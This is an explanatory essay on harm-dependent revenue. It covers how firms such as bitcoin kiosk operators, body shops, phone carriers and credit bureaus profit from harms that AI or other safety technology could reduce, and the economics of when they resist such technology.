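# When firms profit from harms that safer AI would reduce

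## What does it mean for a firm to profit from harm?

Harm-dependent revenue is income that a firm would lose if a particular harm became rarer. Body shops earn money from car crashes, alarm companies earn it from burglaries, and a payment company may collect its fee even when the money goes to a swindler. AI systems can now prevent some of these harms, for instance by braking before the driver does or by spotting a fraudulent transfer. They also cause harms of their own, which better engineering would reduce. Either kind of progress tends to reduce some firm's income. Whether that firm resists the progress, tolerates it or even pays for it is a separate, empirical question.

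A firm profits from harm if it earns more now than it would with fewer crashes or frauds and everything else the same, whatever its motives. A trend in sales can't show how much of its revenue depends on harm, because other factors also affect sales. Boyd Group Services, which runs a large chain of North American body shops, warns shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report* that the whole industry depends on accidents that lead to repairable insurance claims. Boyd estimated that such claims fell by 2 to 4% in the last quarter of 2025, yet sales at its established shops rose by 2.2%, which it credits to its arrangements with insurers. With more claims, it would presumably have sold more still. Boyd's income depends on crashes that are serious enough for owners to report but leave the car repairable.

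### Four ways of earning it

Firms come by harm-dependent revenue in four main ways.

1. Taking a cut of the harmful act: a social network sells advertising space to a fraudster.
2. Repairing the damage: a body shop mends the car after a crash, or a hospital treats a complication of surgery.
3. Selling protection or compensation: security software, insurance and injury lawsuits find their buyers among people who fear a harm or have suffered one.
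4. Selling a product whose failures bring further sales: a carmaker sells the part that replaces its own worn-out part.

Cryptocurrency kiosks provide unusually good figures on how much firms earn from scams. These machines, often in petrol stations and convenience stores, let customers buy Bitcoin with cash and send it to a digital wallet. In the typical scam, a swindler persuades the victim to send the coins to the swindler's wallet, and the kiosk operator keeps its usual markup. *AG Campbell Sues Bitcoin Kiosk Operator For Facilitating Crypto Scams* (2026), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, covers customers who spent $10,000 or more at Bitcoin Depot's machines between August 2023 and January 2025. More than 80% of them had used the machines in connection with scams, and those transactions supplied nearly 60% of the company's revenue in the state. *Attorney General Schwalb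 Sues Crypto ATM Operator*, from the D.C. Attorney General's Office, reports that scams accounted for 93% of deposits during another operator, Athena Bitcoin's, first five months in the District. Athena charged fees of up to 26%, against 3% or less at most other exchanges. Both sets of figures come from offices that were suing the companies, though the District's rest on Athena's own data.

Firms further from the act can also receive a share of the money. *Massachusetts sues Bitcoin Depot*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reports that the convenience-store chain Circle K received millions of dollars in rent for hosting Bitcoin Depot's machines. Unlike a percentage fee, rent does not vary with each fraud. But if the machines could not cover their costs without scams, the rent also depended on scams.

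Repair firms often disclose that they depend on harm, because American securities law requires listed companies to warn investors of important risks. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, LKQ, which distributes replacement car parts, told investors that its business "depends on vehicle accidents" along with mechanical failures and routine maintenance. Accidents create demand for bumpers and doors, and they supply the wrecked cars from which LKQ salvages parts to sell. The company listed accident-avoidance systems among the threats to its business, together with mild winters and laws against using a handheld phone at the wheel. The filing does not give the share of sales that comes from crashes, so it shows that LKQ depends on accidents but not how much.

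Protection and compensation are harder to classify because the seller often reduces the harm that sustains demand for its product. Good security software stops attacks, for example, but people wouldn't need it if there were no attacks. In the fourth form, whether the firm profits from harm depends heavily on contract terms. While a car is under warranty, the maker pays for a failed part, so it has good reason to build the part well. After the warranty expires, the maker can gain a sale from the same failure.

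None of this is discreditable in itself. Somebody has to mend the cars.

### Intent and compliance cost

A firm can earn revenue that depends on harm without causing that harm on purpose. LKQ does not cause crashes, and nothing in its filing suggests that it wants more of them. The kiosk operators are accused of more involvement. The District alleges that swindlers commit the fraud and that Athena "chooses to look the other way" while it collects the fees. Massachusetts goes further and alleges that Bitcoin Depot knowingly facilitated scams and removed safeguards against them. Earning from a harm, tolerating it, removing a safeguard and committing the harm are different acts, and evidence of the first is not evidence of the others.

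Profiting from harm can also be confused with facing high compliance costs, which are a more familiar reason for a firm to oppose a safety rule. If a government required automatic braking, carmakers would have to install the equipment. LKQ, a parts distributor, would install nothing but would still lose sales. If somebody else paid for the brakes, the carmakers' objection to the cost should disappear, but LKQ would still have a reason to object.

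The kiosks are the reverse case, in which compliance is cheap and the lost income is large. Massachusetts says the safeguards Bitcoin Depot dropped included asking questions of customers who were making large transactions. Asking costs little, but the firm loses income if the answers reveal a scam and the sale falls through. Many firms face both kinds of loss at once, so when they publicly object to "cost" they may mean either.

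### Two senses of safer AI

"Safer AI" can mean AI that prevents existing harms, such as crashes and fraud, or AI that causes fewer harms itself because it makes fewer errors, resists attack better or is harder to misuse. The two affect different firms. AI that prevents crashes threatens the income of body shops and parts distributors, most of which have no part in building it. AI that fails less often first affects the companies that develop and deploy it, and then those that earn money from its failures, such as firms that check or correct its output.

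A machine can be safer in one sense without being safer in the other. A driverless car that crashes less often than human drivers takes work from Boyd, which lists driverless vehicles in its annual report as a possible cause of falling claims. The same car may have a fault for which its maker is responsible. Cruise, a robotaxi company, recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. A body shop has little stake in that recall, but it does have a stake in whether robotaxis spread. Anyone who confuses the two senses when arguing about "AI safety" will therefore misjudge who has something to lose.

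### Why existing incentives leave the problem in place

A firm that lets people come to harm sometimes loses customers, faces lawsuits or sees its shares fall, but the market's reaction can depend on who is harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) examined 40 cases from 2001 to 2011 in which British authorities penalised listed companies or their subsidiaries. The authorities normally published nothing until a case had ended, so investors learned of the misconduct and the penalty together. The paper compared each company's share price over the three days around the announcement with what the movement of the wider market would predict. In the 26 cases where the company had wronged its customers or investors, for example by mis-selling financial products, the shares fell by 2.62% relative to that prediction. In the 14 cases where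 outsiders bore the harm, as with lax controls on money laundering, the shares rose by 0.24%, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The sample has only fourteen cases, mostly financial firms, but the result agrees with most earlier studies and makes sense. A saver who reads that their bank failed to stop strangers laundering money has little reason to fear for their savings. Reputation protects the people a firm needs to keep, and it may not protect even them. Kiosk victims were customers, but the District's lawsuit describes hidden fees, a refusal to give refunds and elderly victims who are less likely to report fraud, so their dissatisfaction was unlikely to lead to lost business.

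With AI, the victim is often an outsider. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats this as a market failure, meaning that a product costs less to develop than its total cost to society. Its example is a system that lets users create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that does not appear in the developer's accounts. The report also finds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a harm is spread over a million people, none of them may have a loss worth suing over, and if nobody can tell which system caused it, the victims cannot identify whom to sue.

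Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm caused, is the usual remedy for costs that a firm imposes on others. Bengio and colleagues are uncertain how well it fits general-purpose AI. Responsibility is spread across the model developer, the company that builds an application on the model, the business that deploys the application and the person who uses it, and outsiders rarely see how the developer managed the risk. Competition can also discourage caution, since a developer that delays a release for further testing may fall behind a less careful rival. Customers cannot always penalize a risky product by switching to another. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that when nearly all generative AI systems carry the same risk and demand for them is strong, even perfect competition leaves that risk out of the price.

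Securities filings give some direct evidence of which AI harms companies expect to pay for. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems, and checked whether each company had warned investors of that type of risk. American law requires a warning only where a reasonable investor would think the risk important, so the filings roughly indicate which harms affect a company's finances. Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk, before the incident or in their next filing, for 67% of system failures (incidents in which AI malfunctioned, erred or was attacked), compared with 2% of incidents involving damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

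The share of system failures that went undisclosed fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For harms to society at large, it barely moved, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since. The gap also appears within single companies. Alphabet, for example, had warned beforehand of the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures but in none of its harms to society. Fraud ought to worry a company, yet 42% of fraud incidents went undisclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute this to cases such as deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook, where the people deceived bear the loss and the law largely shields the platform from liability for what others post.

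The study covers companies' warnings, not their costs, so a missing warning could mean either that the harm cost the company nothing or that the company did not disclose the cost. It also leaves out firms that did not file with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, including OpenAI. Even so, these limits do not easily explain the division between harms that someone can make the company pay for and harms that no one can.

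Ordinary incentives work in much of the field. *Whose Risks Count?* itself suggests this for system failures, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It argues that distorted incentives are a serious worry for catastrophic accidents, where competition for market share and the industry's shared reputation both weaken the motive for care. There is far less sign of distortion for product accidents and frequent minor accidents. A developer whose model keeps failing its paying users has good reason to fix it.

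However, harm-dependent revenue is a different problem from diffuse harm, and harder to fix. A firm that bears none of the cost of a harm has no financial reason to prevent it, and if it also earns from the harm, it has a financial reason to let it continue. A fine or damages award larger than the price of the safeguard is enough to move an indifferent firm, but for a firm that earns from the harm, the penalty must exceed the price of the safeguard plus the lost income. That income depends on the firm's margins and on what else it could sell.

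### Money, conduct and outcome

An incentive does not show that a firm acted on it. LKQ and Boyd both tell investors that safer cars could hurt their business, but neither statement is evidence that the company has lobbied against anything. To show that revenue dependent on a harm shaped events, we need to know how much money depended on the harm, what the firm did, and what happened to the firm and the harm afterwards. The following sections try to establish this for specific episodes, as far as the evidence allows. An objection from a firm with a financial interest may still be sound, and it should be answered on its merits.

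The evidence on Bitcoin Depot is uneven. It is fairly clear that the company made money from scams, which accounted for nearly 60% of its revenue in one state. The evidence about its conduct consists of allegations that it ignored its own employees' warnings, dropped safeguards, and told investors that scams were a risk without adding that they were a major source of revenue. Massachusetts sued in February 2026, and the company filed for bankruptcy in May. By then, states such as Tennessee and Indiana had banned bitcoin ATMs, according to 650 KENI's *North America's Largest Bitcoin ATM Operator Files For Bankruptcy* (2026). The VW Independent's *ATM Crypto refunds may be available* (2026) reported that the company had shut down its network by the end of June. We can't tell from the bankruptcy whether fewer people now lose their savings or the swindlers have simply found another way to collect.

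## When does a firm gain by resisting a safety technology?

Suppose an AI system is about to make some harm rarer, as automatic braking does with crashes. A firm that earns money from the harm could try to hold the system up by lobbying, by suing or by persuading buyers to distrust it. Resistance pays if the profit the firm can expect to save exceeds what the campaign costs it:

**Net gain from resisting = q × T × (m·s·d·R − N) − C − E**

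- R is the firm's yearly revenue.
- s is the share of that revenue that depends on the harm.
- d is the fraction of the harm that the technology removes.
- m is the contribution margin, the part of each dollar of revenue left over after the costs that vary with each case, such as paint and parts at a body shop.
- N is the yearly profit the firm would make by selling the safer substitute itself.
- T is the number of years of delay the firm seeks.
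- q is the amount by which the campaign raises the chance of getting that delay.
- C is the cost of the campaign.
- E is the expected legal and reputational cost of having resisted.

The margin m is usually larger than the firm's overall profit rate. A body shop that makes 5 cents of profit per dollar of sales may lose 30 cents of profit for each dollar of lost sales, because its rent stays the same. The formula assumes that revenue falls in proportion to the harm, which is a simplification. A system that made crashes less severe, so that more cars were repaired instead of written off, would bring a body shop more work.

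A hypothetical firm has annual revenue of $1 billion, a fifth of it from crashes, and a profit margin of 30%. A technology that prevents half of all crashes would reduce its profit by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $30m a year, but the firm could earn back $10m a year by selling the technology. Each year of delay is therefore worth $20m to the firm, and a three-year delay is worth $60m. If a campaign raises the chance of that delay by 25 percentage points, its expected benefit is $15m. The campaign costs $4m, and lawsuits and lost goodwill cost another $5m, so the firm's expected gain from resisting is $6m.

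Changing one number at a time can reverse the answer:

| What changes | N | E | q | Net gain from resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10m | $5m | 0.25 | +$6m |
| The substitute earns more | $35m | $5m | 0.25 | −$12.75m |
| Lawsuits and lost goodwill cost more | $10m | $15m | 0.25 | −$4m |
| The campaign achieves less | $10m | $5m | 0.10 | −$3m |

When N reaches $35m, the firm earns more from the technology than it did from the crashes, so it should want the technology sooner. When E reaches $15m, the firm still loses $20m a year if the technology arrives, but being seen to resist it would cost the firm too much.

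Resistance stops being profitable well before the substitute replaces all the lost income. With the other numbers as in the starting case, the firm breaks even on resistance when the substitute brings in N = $18m, although the loss is $30m. If a campaign for the technology also cost $4m and shifted the odds by the same amount, with no legal risk, it would be profitable only once N passed about $35.3m. Between those two figures, the firm does best by spending nothing on either campaign.

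The formula treats the loss as immediate, whereas cars with automatic brakes replace older cars gradually. A three-year delay still eventually saves the firm three years of the full loss, because each stage of the decline comes three years later. But much of that money may be many years away, so managers will value it less.

### Why the incumbent wants the invention less

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why an incumbent, a firm already established in the market, values a new product less than a newcomer does. He compared the gains from an invention that cuts the cost of making a product for a monopolist that already sells it and for an inventor who licenses the idea to an industry of competing firms. If the monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ after it, the monopolist gains only P′ − P. If the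 saving is large enough, the inventor can collect royalties equal to P′ and has no earlier profit to lose, so the inventor gains P more than the monopolist.

When the saving is smaller, the inventor can charge no more per unit than the invention saves, because licensed firms can go back to the old method. A monopolist still gains less than the inventor, because it sells fewer units and so saves on fewer. Economists later named this the replacement effect. In the example above, a substitute that earns $35m a year is worth that much to a newcomer but only $5m a year to the incumbent, which would lose $30m of crash income.

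Arrow's argument on its own better explains why a firm would neglect a safety technology than why it would resist one. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and a monopolist that dislikes its own invention can leave it unused. It has nobody to resist until an outsider can bring the technology to market.

An outsider also weakens the replacement effect. If the incumbent cannot stop a newcomer, it loses the old profit whatever it does and can only choose whether to earn N as well. *Product Innovation Incentives*, a reply to Arrow, points out that Arrow's monopolist faces no risk that a rival will innovate first. It also shows that Arrow's ranking can reverse when the invention is a new product sold alongside the old one. In its model, a monopolist selling both has a stronger incentive to innovate than a firm that would face a rival selling the old product, provided the new product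 is the better of the two, as a safer product often is. The incumbent's reluctance should therefore matter most where the incumbent controls the timing, for example through patents or influence over a regulator.

### Who pays for the campaign

Delaying a safety technology usually helps every firm in the trade, including those that gave nothing to the campaign for delay. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains when one member of a group will still pay for a shared benefit. If the benefit is worth V to the whole group and costs C, a member will pay for all of it alone when its own gain is larger than C, which means its fraction of V must be larger than C/V.

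Suppose a $4m campaign is worth $20m to an industry, so that C/V is one-fifth. A firm with a quarter of the stake gets $5m, so it will pay for the whole campaign alone, and the other firms will benefit without paying. If the industry instead has ten equal firms, each gets $2m, so none will pay for the campaign alone, although together they would gain $16m. They need an association, which is easier to organise among ten firms than ten thousand. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He also cites an estimate by the political scientist V. O. Key that in almost half of trade associations a handful of members bore nearly half the cost.

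The people a safety technology would protect may each gain too little to lobby for it. If safer brakes save 100 million drivers a total of $300m a year, each driver gains $3 a year and has little reason to read the proposed standard or write to a legislator about it.

Olson thought individual industries had disproportionate power over matters peculiar to themselves, where they were often the only organised force, while business as a whole had no such advantage. The National Association of Manufacturers, for example, was funded by very large companies but still failed to stop measures it opposed. An industry resisting a safety technology should therefore have more influence in a technical committee than in a national debate. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, tentatively supports this, with its author 65% confident that lobbying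 works better on issues that get little public attention.

### What a campaign can obtain

In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) listed four things an industry would want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of rivals, power over substitutes and complementary products, and fixed prices. Subsidies are less attractive because they draw in new firms that share the money. Power over substitutes is the most relevant to resisting a safety technology. Butter producers wanted to suppress margarine, and building unions used building codes to oppose materials that saved labour.

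Stigler tested the idea mainly on trucks and railways. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, which competed with railways mostly over short distances. If the railways had influenced the limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones. As predicted, the limit on four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles in a state's average rail haul, after allowing for the number of farm trucks and the quality of the roads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

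The three factors together account for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A correlation across 48 states can't show who wrote the laws, though the Texas and Louisiana rule is hard to explain as concern for the road surface. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, so the public's interest in its highways probably influenced the rules too, but an industry can still use a rule with a good purpose against a competitor.

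Stigler's article is the usual reference for regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry more than the public, though Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the phrase never appears in it. The article's best-known claim, that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", is too strong. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of the broader insight, as described in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022).

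Lobbying can be profitable even when it only slightly changes a policy's chance of becoming law. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, fitted a model of competing lobbies to spending records for 538 energy policies in the US Congress of 2007–08, 45 of which became law. Kang estimates that a single group would have to spend at least $3m to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, even with nobody lobbying against it. The estimated average returns were still 137 to 152%, because the average policy was worth over $500m to the group concerned, which makes a 1.2-point change worth over $6m.

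At that price, the invented firm's $4m would buy about 1.6 percentage points in Congress instead of 25, which is worth less than $1m with $60m at stake. A firm lobbying Congress would need a delay worth about $250m to recover the cost of a $3m campaign, not counting any lawsuits. A q of 0.25 might be realistic for a firm lobbying a state agency or a standards committee, but Kang's data do not cover those. It is much less plausible for a federal statute, unless the firm belongs to a large coalition.

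Large coalitions can shift the odds further. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have capped American carbon emissions and let firms trade permits, but the Senate never passed it. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy*, Meng and Rode (2019) used share prices to estimate how much each listed firm stood to gain or lose, then compared this with what it spent on lobbying. They calculate that lobbying cut the bill's chances of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion.

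*Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a summary from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute, reports that lobbying lowered the climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Firms expecting to lose from the bill had more effect than firms expecting to gain, although the expected winners spent more. If that holds elsewhere, makers of safety technology would need to spend considerably more than the firms that would lose from it just to match their influence. This evidence comes from only one bill, though, and the 55% is a model's estimate of the bill's chances without lobbying.

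### Supporting a rule to hurt a rival

A firm may also gain from a safety rule that costs it money, if the rule costs its rivals more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this tactic with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising a rival's costs doesn't require selling at a loss, and it is profitable even if the rival survives, because a competitor with higher costs produces less, which raises the price every firm can charge. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which can exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

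By their test, it pays if the leading firm, at its current output, can raise its price by more than its average cost rises. Suppose a testing requirement adds $2 per unit to a large manufacturer's costs and $5 per unit to its small competitors' costs. If the market price then rises by $3, the large firm makes an extra dollar per unit. If customers would stop buying at any increase, it gains nothing. Where it is hard for new firms to enter, a rule that raises every firm's costs equally can even increase the whole industry's profits.

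This affects two terms in the formula, N and T. If a firm already meets the standard, its extra profit from a mandate (a law requiring the technology) can be added to N, which pushes it towards support. A firm that dislikes a new technology can also gain its T years of delay by asking for a standard that the newcomer will struggle to meet, while still arguing for safety.

A rule that burdens small firms more than large ones may still be worth having. According to Conversable Economist, Peltzman's examples include the US requirement that drug companies prove new drugs safe and effective, whose costs large companies bear more easily than small innovators do, but few patients would want it repealed for that reason.

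R Street, a think tank that prefers private governance to regulation, applies the argument to AI that itself causes less harm. It suggests that large developers under pressure from cheaper competitors have reason to back onerous safety rules, while sincere safety advocates supply the moral case. Bruce Yandle named this pairing "Bootleggers and Baptists". This establishes a motive and an opportunity, but R Street names no developer that has profited from a safety rule in this way, and the same rules could cost a large developer more than they cost anyone else.

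### The cost that comes later

E is the term a court can change, and its size depends heavily on timing. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied DuPont, which emitted the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. DuPont was causing a harm rather than resisting a technology, but the calculation about future penalties is the same. An earlier version of the paper concludes from internal documents that came out at trial that polluting made sense for shareholders even if DuPont foresaw the lawsuits, because the payments came so many years after the emissions. Shapira and Zingales had argued in 2017 that this could hold even where preventing the pollution cost less than the damage to people's health. They also found that liability, regulation and reputation all failed partly because the company controlled most of the information.

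A longer delay before a judgment can make resistance profitable for the invented firm. Suppose resisting carries a one-in-five chance of a $100m judgment, and the firm discounts future money at 7% a year. If the judgment would come in five years, its expected cost today is about $14m, and the firm loses $3m by resisting. If it would come in twenty years, its expected cost today is about $5m, and the firm gains nearly $6m.

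Ordinary lobbying is legal, so E is often close to zero for a firm that argues openly and much larger for one that hides evidence. The reputational part of E tends to be smaller when the people harmed are outsiders, as in the British enforcement cases described earlier.

### Who fights, who keeps quiet and who changes sides

The firms that depend most on a harm will not always lobby hardest against technology that reduces it. Suppose a body shop and a conglomerate have the same margin and face the same safety technology. The body shop has $2m of revenue, 90% of it from crashes, and loses $270,000 a year. Raising the chance of a three-year delay by 25 percentage points is worth about $200,000 to it, so it will pay its trade association dues rather than lobby on its own. The conglomerate has $20 billion of revenue, and although only 3% of it comes from crashes, it loses $90m a year and can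 easily justify its own lobbyists. But a scandal would cost the conglomerate more because it has other products to protect, so it may prefer to lobby through a trade association.

Open resistance should be most common where a few large firms bear most of the loss, have little else to sell, and face a decision that someone can postpone. It should be rare when the technology spreads through ordinary purchases, because lobbyists cannot stop millions of customers from choosing a better car.

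Silence should be very common. Firms in trades made up of many small firms stay silent because, as Olson argued, each can leave the lobbying to others. Firms with a half-decent substitute stay silent because they sit between the two break-even points, where neither fighting nor converting is profitable. Silent firms leave few records, so anyone who collects well-known cases will find too many firms that fought or converted, and may conclude that conflict is the normal response.

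We should expect a firm to stop resisting a safety technology when it stands to earn more from selling it, or when resistance is no longer likely to succeed. The first reason may explain why DuPont came to back international limits on ozone-destroying chemicals. The second can apply once a court has ruled or a competitor has shipped the product. An incumbent that spent years objecting may then start selling the technology within months, even if its earlier objections were sincere. We can tell the two reasons apart by checking whether the firm had its substitute ready before it changed its position or began work on one after it had lost. Insurers are harder to classify because they can reprice their policies as the risk falls.

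### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for whether the objection is true. Only evidence about the technology can settle that.

This account also treats the firm as a single decision-maker who cares only about profit. A surgeon on a fixed salary may dislike a machine that checks her decisions, and an owner who objects to government interference in his workshop may fund a campaign that loses money. Professional pride can instead lead engineers to press for a safer design that their employer would be better off without. Workers' interest in keeping their jobs can differ from the firm's interest in profit. The building unions Stigler described fought labour-saving materials that contractors may well have profited from.

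The people who make a company's decisions may not be the ones who gain from them. Arrow observed that managers whose firms belong to scattered shareholders don't receive the full reward for their decisions. A head of repairs whose bonus depends on this year's repairs has reason to resist a sensor that another division is about to sell, even when N is large enough that the shareholders would want it sold right away.

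## How have companies blocked devices that would have shrunk their market?

The formula in the previous section predicts open resistance where a few firms bear most of a loss and someone can postpone the decision. Five American phone carriers were in roughly that position in 2013, and three credit bureaus had been in it for years. Title insurers, most of them small, had to rely on a trade association. All of these companies sold protection against a harm and faced a device that would have reduced customers' need for that protection. Only the title insurers faced AI, software that judges whether anyone else has a claim on a house. The phone lock and the credit freeze are much simpler, but they are old enough for us to see how the resistance ended.

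### Phone theft and the kill switch

In 2013 most Americans bought their phones from carriers, which often also sold them insurance against loss, theft and damage. Thieves stole about 3.1 million phones in the US that year, nearly twice as many as in 2012, according to Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015). Duckworth's *Study shows kill switch in mobile phones could save consumers* (2014) estimated, partly from a survey of 1,200 smartphone owners, that Americans spent $5.5 billion a year on premium phone insurance from their carriers and $1.1 billion replacing stolen phones.

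A kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone disable it remotely, so the thief has little to sell. Samsung wanted to preload one called LoJack, made by the Canadian company Absolute Software. Part of LoJack was built into the phone's firmware, so it would survive a reinstall of the operating system, and the owner controlled LoJack through an app. Computerworld reported that LoJack normally cost $30 a year, which also covered recovery of the phone or compensation of up to $600. According to John Livingstone, who ran Absolute at the time, Samsung offered carriers the kill switch for free, with recovery as a paid extra.

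Carriers had to approve any app pre-installed on the phones they sold, so they could block the free version of the kill switch for stolen phones by rejecting it. George Gascón, San Francisco's district attorney, told the Associated Press that AT&T, Verizon, Sprint, T-Mobile and U.S. Cellular all did so (Collins 2013, *Carriers reject kill switch for stolen smartphones*). According to an August 2013 email that prosecutors had read, Samsung had already installed the software on phones ready for shipment, and the carriers ordered it removed as a standard feature. Customers who wanted the protection then had to download the app and subscribe.

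Gascón accused the carriers of refusing a kill switch so that they could "make money hand over fist on insurance premiums", according to ABA Journal's *Carriers nix proposed 'kill switch' solution to problem of rampant smartphone thefts*. He inferred this from emails between a senior vice president at Samsung and a software developer, which at best show what other parties believed about the carriers. An email from a carrier would be much stronger evidence. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, wrote to the five carriers' chief executives in December 2013 to ask about their reasons, according to Zeman (2013), *New York Wants to Know Why Carriers Nixed Kill Switch*.

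Verizon denied rejecting anything, but its account changed. It first told Computerworld that no manufacturer had made a free kill switch available to it. Then it acknowledged evaluating one and said Samsung had found unresolved technical and logistical problems. Later it said the app had failed the evaluation. The changes look bad for Verizon, though the app may have failed for good reasons.

The insurance money makes Gascón's theory plausible. Duckworth calculated that if kill switches sharply reduced theft, customers would save $2.3 billion a year by swapping the carriers' premium policies for basic cover from other companies. But that figure is revenue rather than profit, it rests partly on what people said they would do, and the carriers may have kept only part of it. The policies also covered more than theft. According to Consumer Reports, about three-fifths of the 5.2 million phones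 that Americans lost or had stolen in 2014 were lost, and a kill switch would not have replaced those.

The carriers left most of the public argument to their trade group, CTIA. It warned that hackers could take over a kill switch and disable phones, including those that the Department of Defense and the police relied on. This was a reasonable worry about design, and James Moran, a security adviser at the international trade group GSMA, said the difficulty was triggering a kill switch securely. Apple's version, Activation Lock, showed one way to limit the danger, because it stopped anyone from reactivating an erased phone without the owner's Apple ID and password.

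As an alternative, CTIA promoted a database of stolen phones that participating networks would refuse to activate. But the database covered only a handful of countries, and thieves could sell phones abroad. CTIA acknowledged that more foreign carriers needed to join.

Apple bypassed the carriers by building the lock into its operating system, iOS 7, in September 2013. Minnesota then passed the first state law on kill switches, and California followed in August 2014 with a law covering phones made from July 2015. CTIA opposed the mandates but announced a voluntary anti-theft commitment in April 2014. By June, Google and Microsoft had said they would add kill switches too. Android phones were slow to get them, and Consumer Reports thought performance problems were the likely cause, so at least some of the technical difficulty was probably real.

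Phone theft fell at about the time Apple introduced its activation lock. SC Magazine's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of kill switch* cites official figures showing that iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York from January 2013 to December 2014. Robberies of all phones fell by 27% and 16%, respectively. In London, average monthly phone thefts halved after September 2013. Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015) dates the iPhone figures to the 12 months after Apple introduced the lock. A decline measured from January 2013 could have begun before the lock existed.

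The officials who published these numbers had campaigned for kill switches, and other crime was also falling. MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers* reports that San Francisco robberies involving smartphones fell by 22% between 2015 and 2016, while larceny fell by 8% and property crime by 9%. Phone robberies fell faster, but part of their decline may have had nothing to do with phones. Consumer Reports estimated 2.1 million phone thefts nationally in 2014, a million fewer than in 2013, but it had changed its survey method in between.

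In New York, iPhone thefts fell by 17% in the first five months of 2014, while thefts of Samsung phones rose by 51%. Schneiderman concluded that thieves had learned to target phones without a lock. Elmer-DeWitt (2014) disputed this in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*. Thefts of Samsung phones would also rise if more people carried them. If Schneiderman was right, the lock protected iPhone owners but shifted some thefts onto people whose phones didn't have one yet. California's law can't explain the falls up to 2014 because it didn't yet apply, though the prospect of a law may have led manufacturers to add locks sooner.

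### Credit fraud and the security freeze

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion sell lenders records of how Americans borrow and repay. They also sell the people in those records monitoring that alerts them to suspicious activity. In *Equifax Breach Testimony of Mike Litt*, Litt (2017) put the price at $10 to $20 a month. He worked for the consumer group U.S. PIRG, which had long campaigned for a better alternative.

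A security freeze stops a credit bureau from sharing someone's report with new lenders. Most lenders won't open an account without seeing the report, so a thief with a stolen Social Security number usually can't open one. Litt told Common Dreams (2015) that monitoring may alert customers only after the fraud has happened. Litt also testified that people who freeze their files at all three bureaus and check their free reports every three or four months don't really need monitoring. The freeze therefore threatened the bureaus' income from monitoring subscriptions. It also stopped them from selling a frozen report to a new lender until the customer lifted the freeze.

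States began, one by one, to require credit bureaus to offer freezes. AARP, which represents older Americans, told the Federal Trade Commission in *Credit Report Freezes* (2008) that the number of states with such laws had grown greatly in two years. Slashdot's *Credit Industry Opposes Anti-ID Theft Method* summarizes a USA Today opinion piece that said the bureaus disliked these laws and warned readers to expect a push for a weaker federal law that would override them. This is thin evidence of lobbying, since it is an opinion piece and doesn't report who met whom or what they spent.

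The credit bureaus' income from freezes and monitoring is easier to see. They charged for freezes where state law allowed it and marketed monitoring subscriptions hard. In January 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau acted against Equifax and TransUnion over deceptive marketing of those subscriptions.

Later that year Equifax disclosed that thieves had taken its records, including birth dates and Social Security numbers, which remain useful to criminals for decades. Krebs on Security (2018) reported a survey-based estimate that frightened customers spent $1.4 billion on freeze fees after the breach. In November 2017 the Consumer Federation of America (2017) and other groups asked the chief executives of all three bureaus how much extra they were earning from freezes and monitoring because of the breach. Charging a fee gives a bureau a reason to tolerate the freeze, but it also discourages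 people from using it.

Congress ended the fees in 2018, in a law meant mainly to loosen bank regulation. From 21 September anyone in the country could place a freeze for free, and parents could get one for a child under 16, whose stolen identity might otherwise go unnoticed until the child first applied for credit, as Krebs on Security (2018) explained. The same provision overrode the state freeze laws. PIRG objected that the federal replacement could weaken people's protection, and Consumers Union, another advocacy group, feared it would prevent states from passing stronger protections. The old prediction was half right, since the bureaus lost the fees but no longer had to face states writing stricter freeze laws. It is not clear whether they asked for that exchange.

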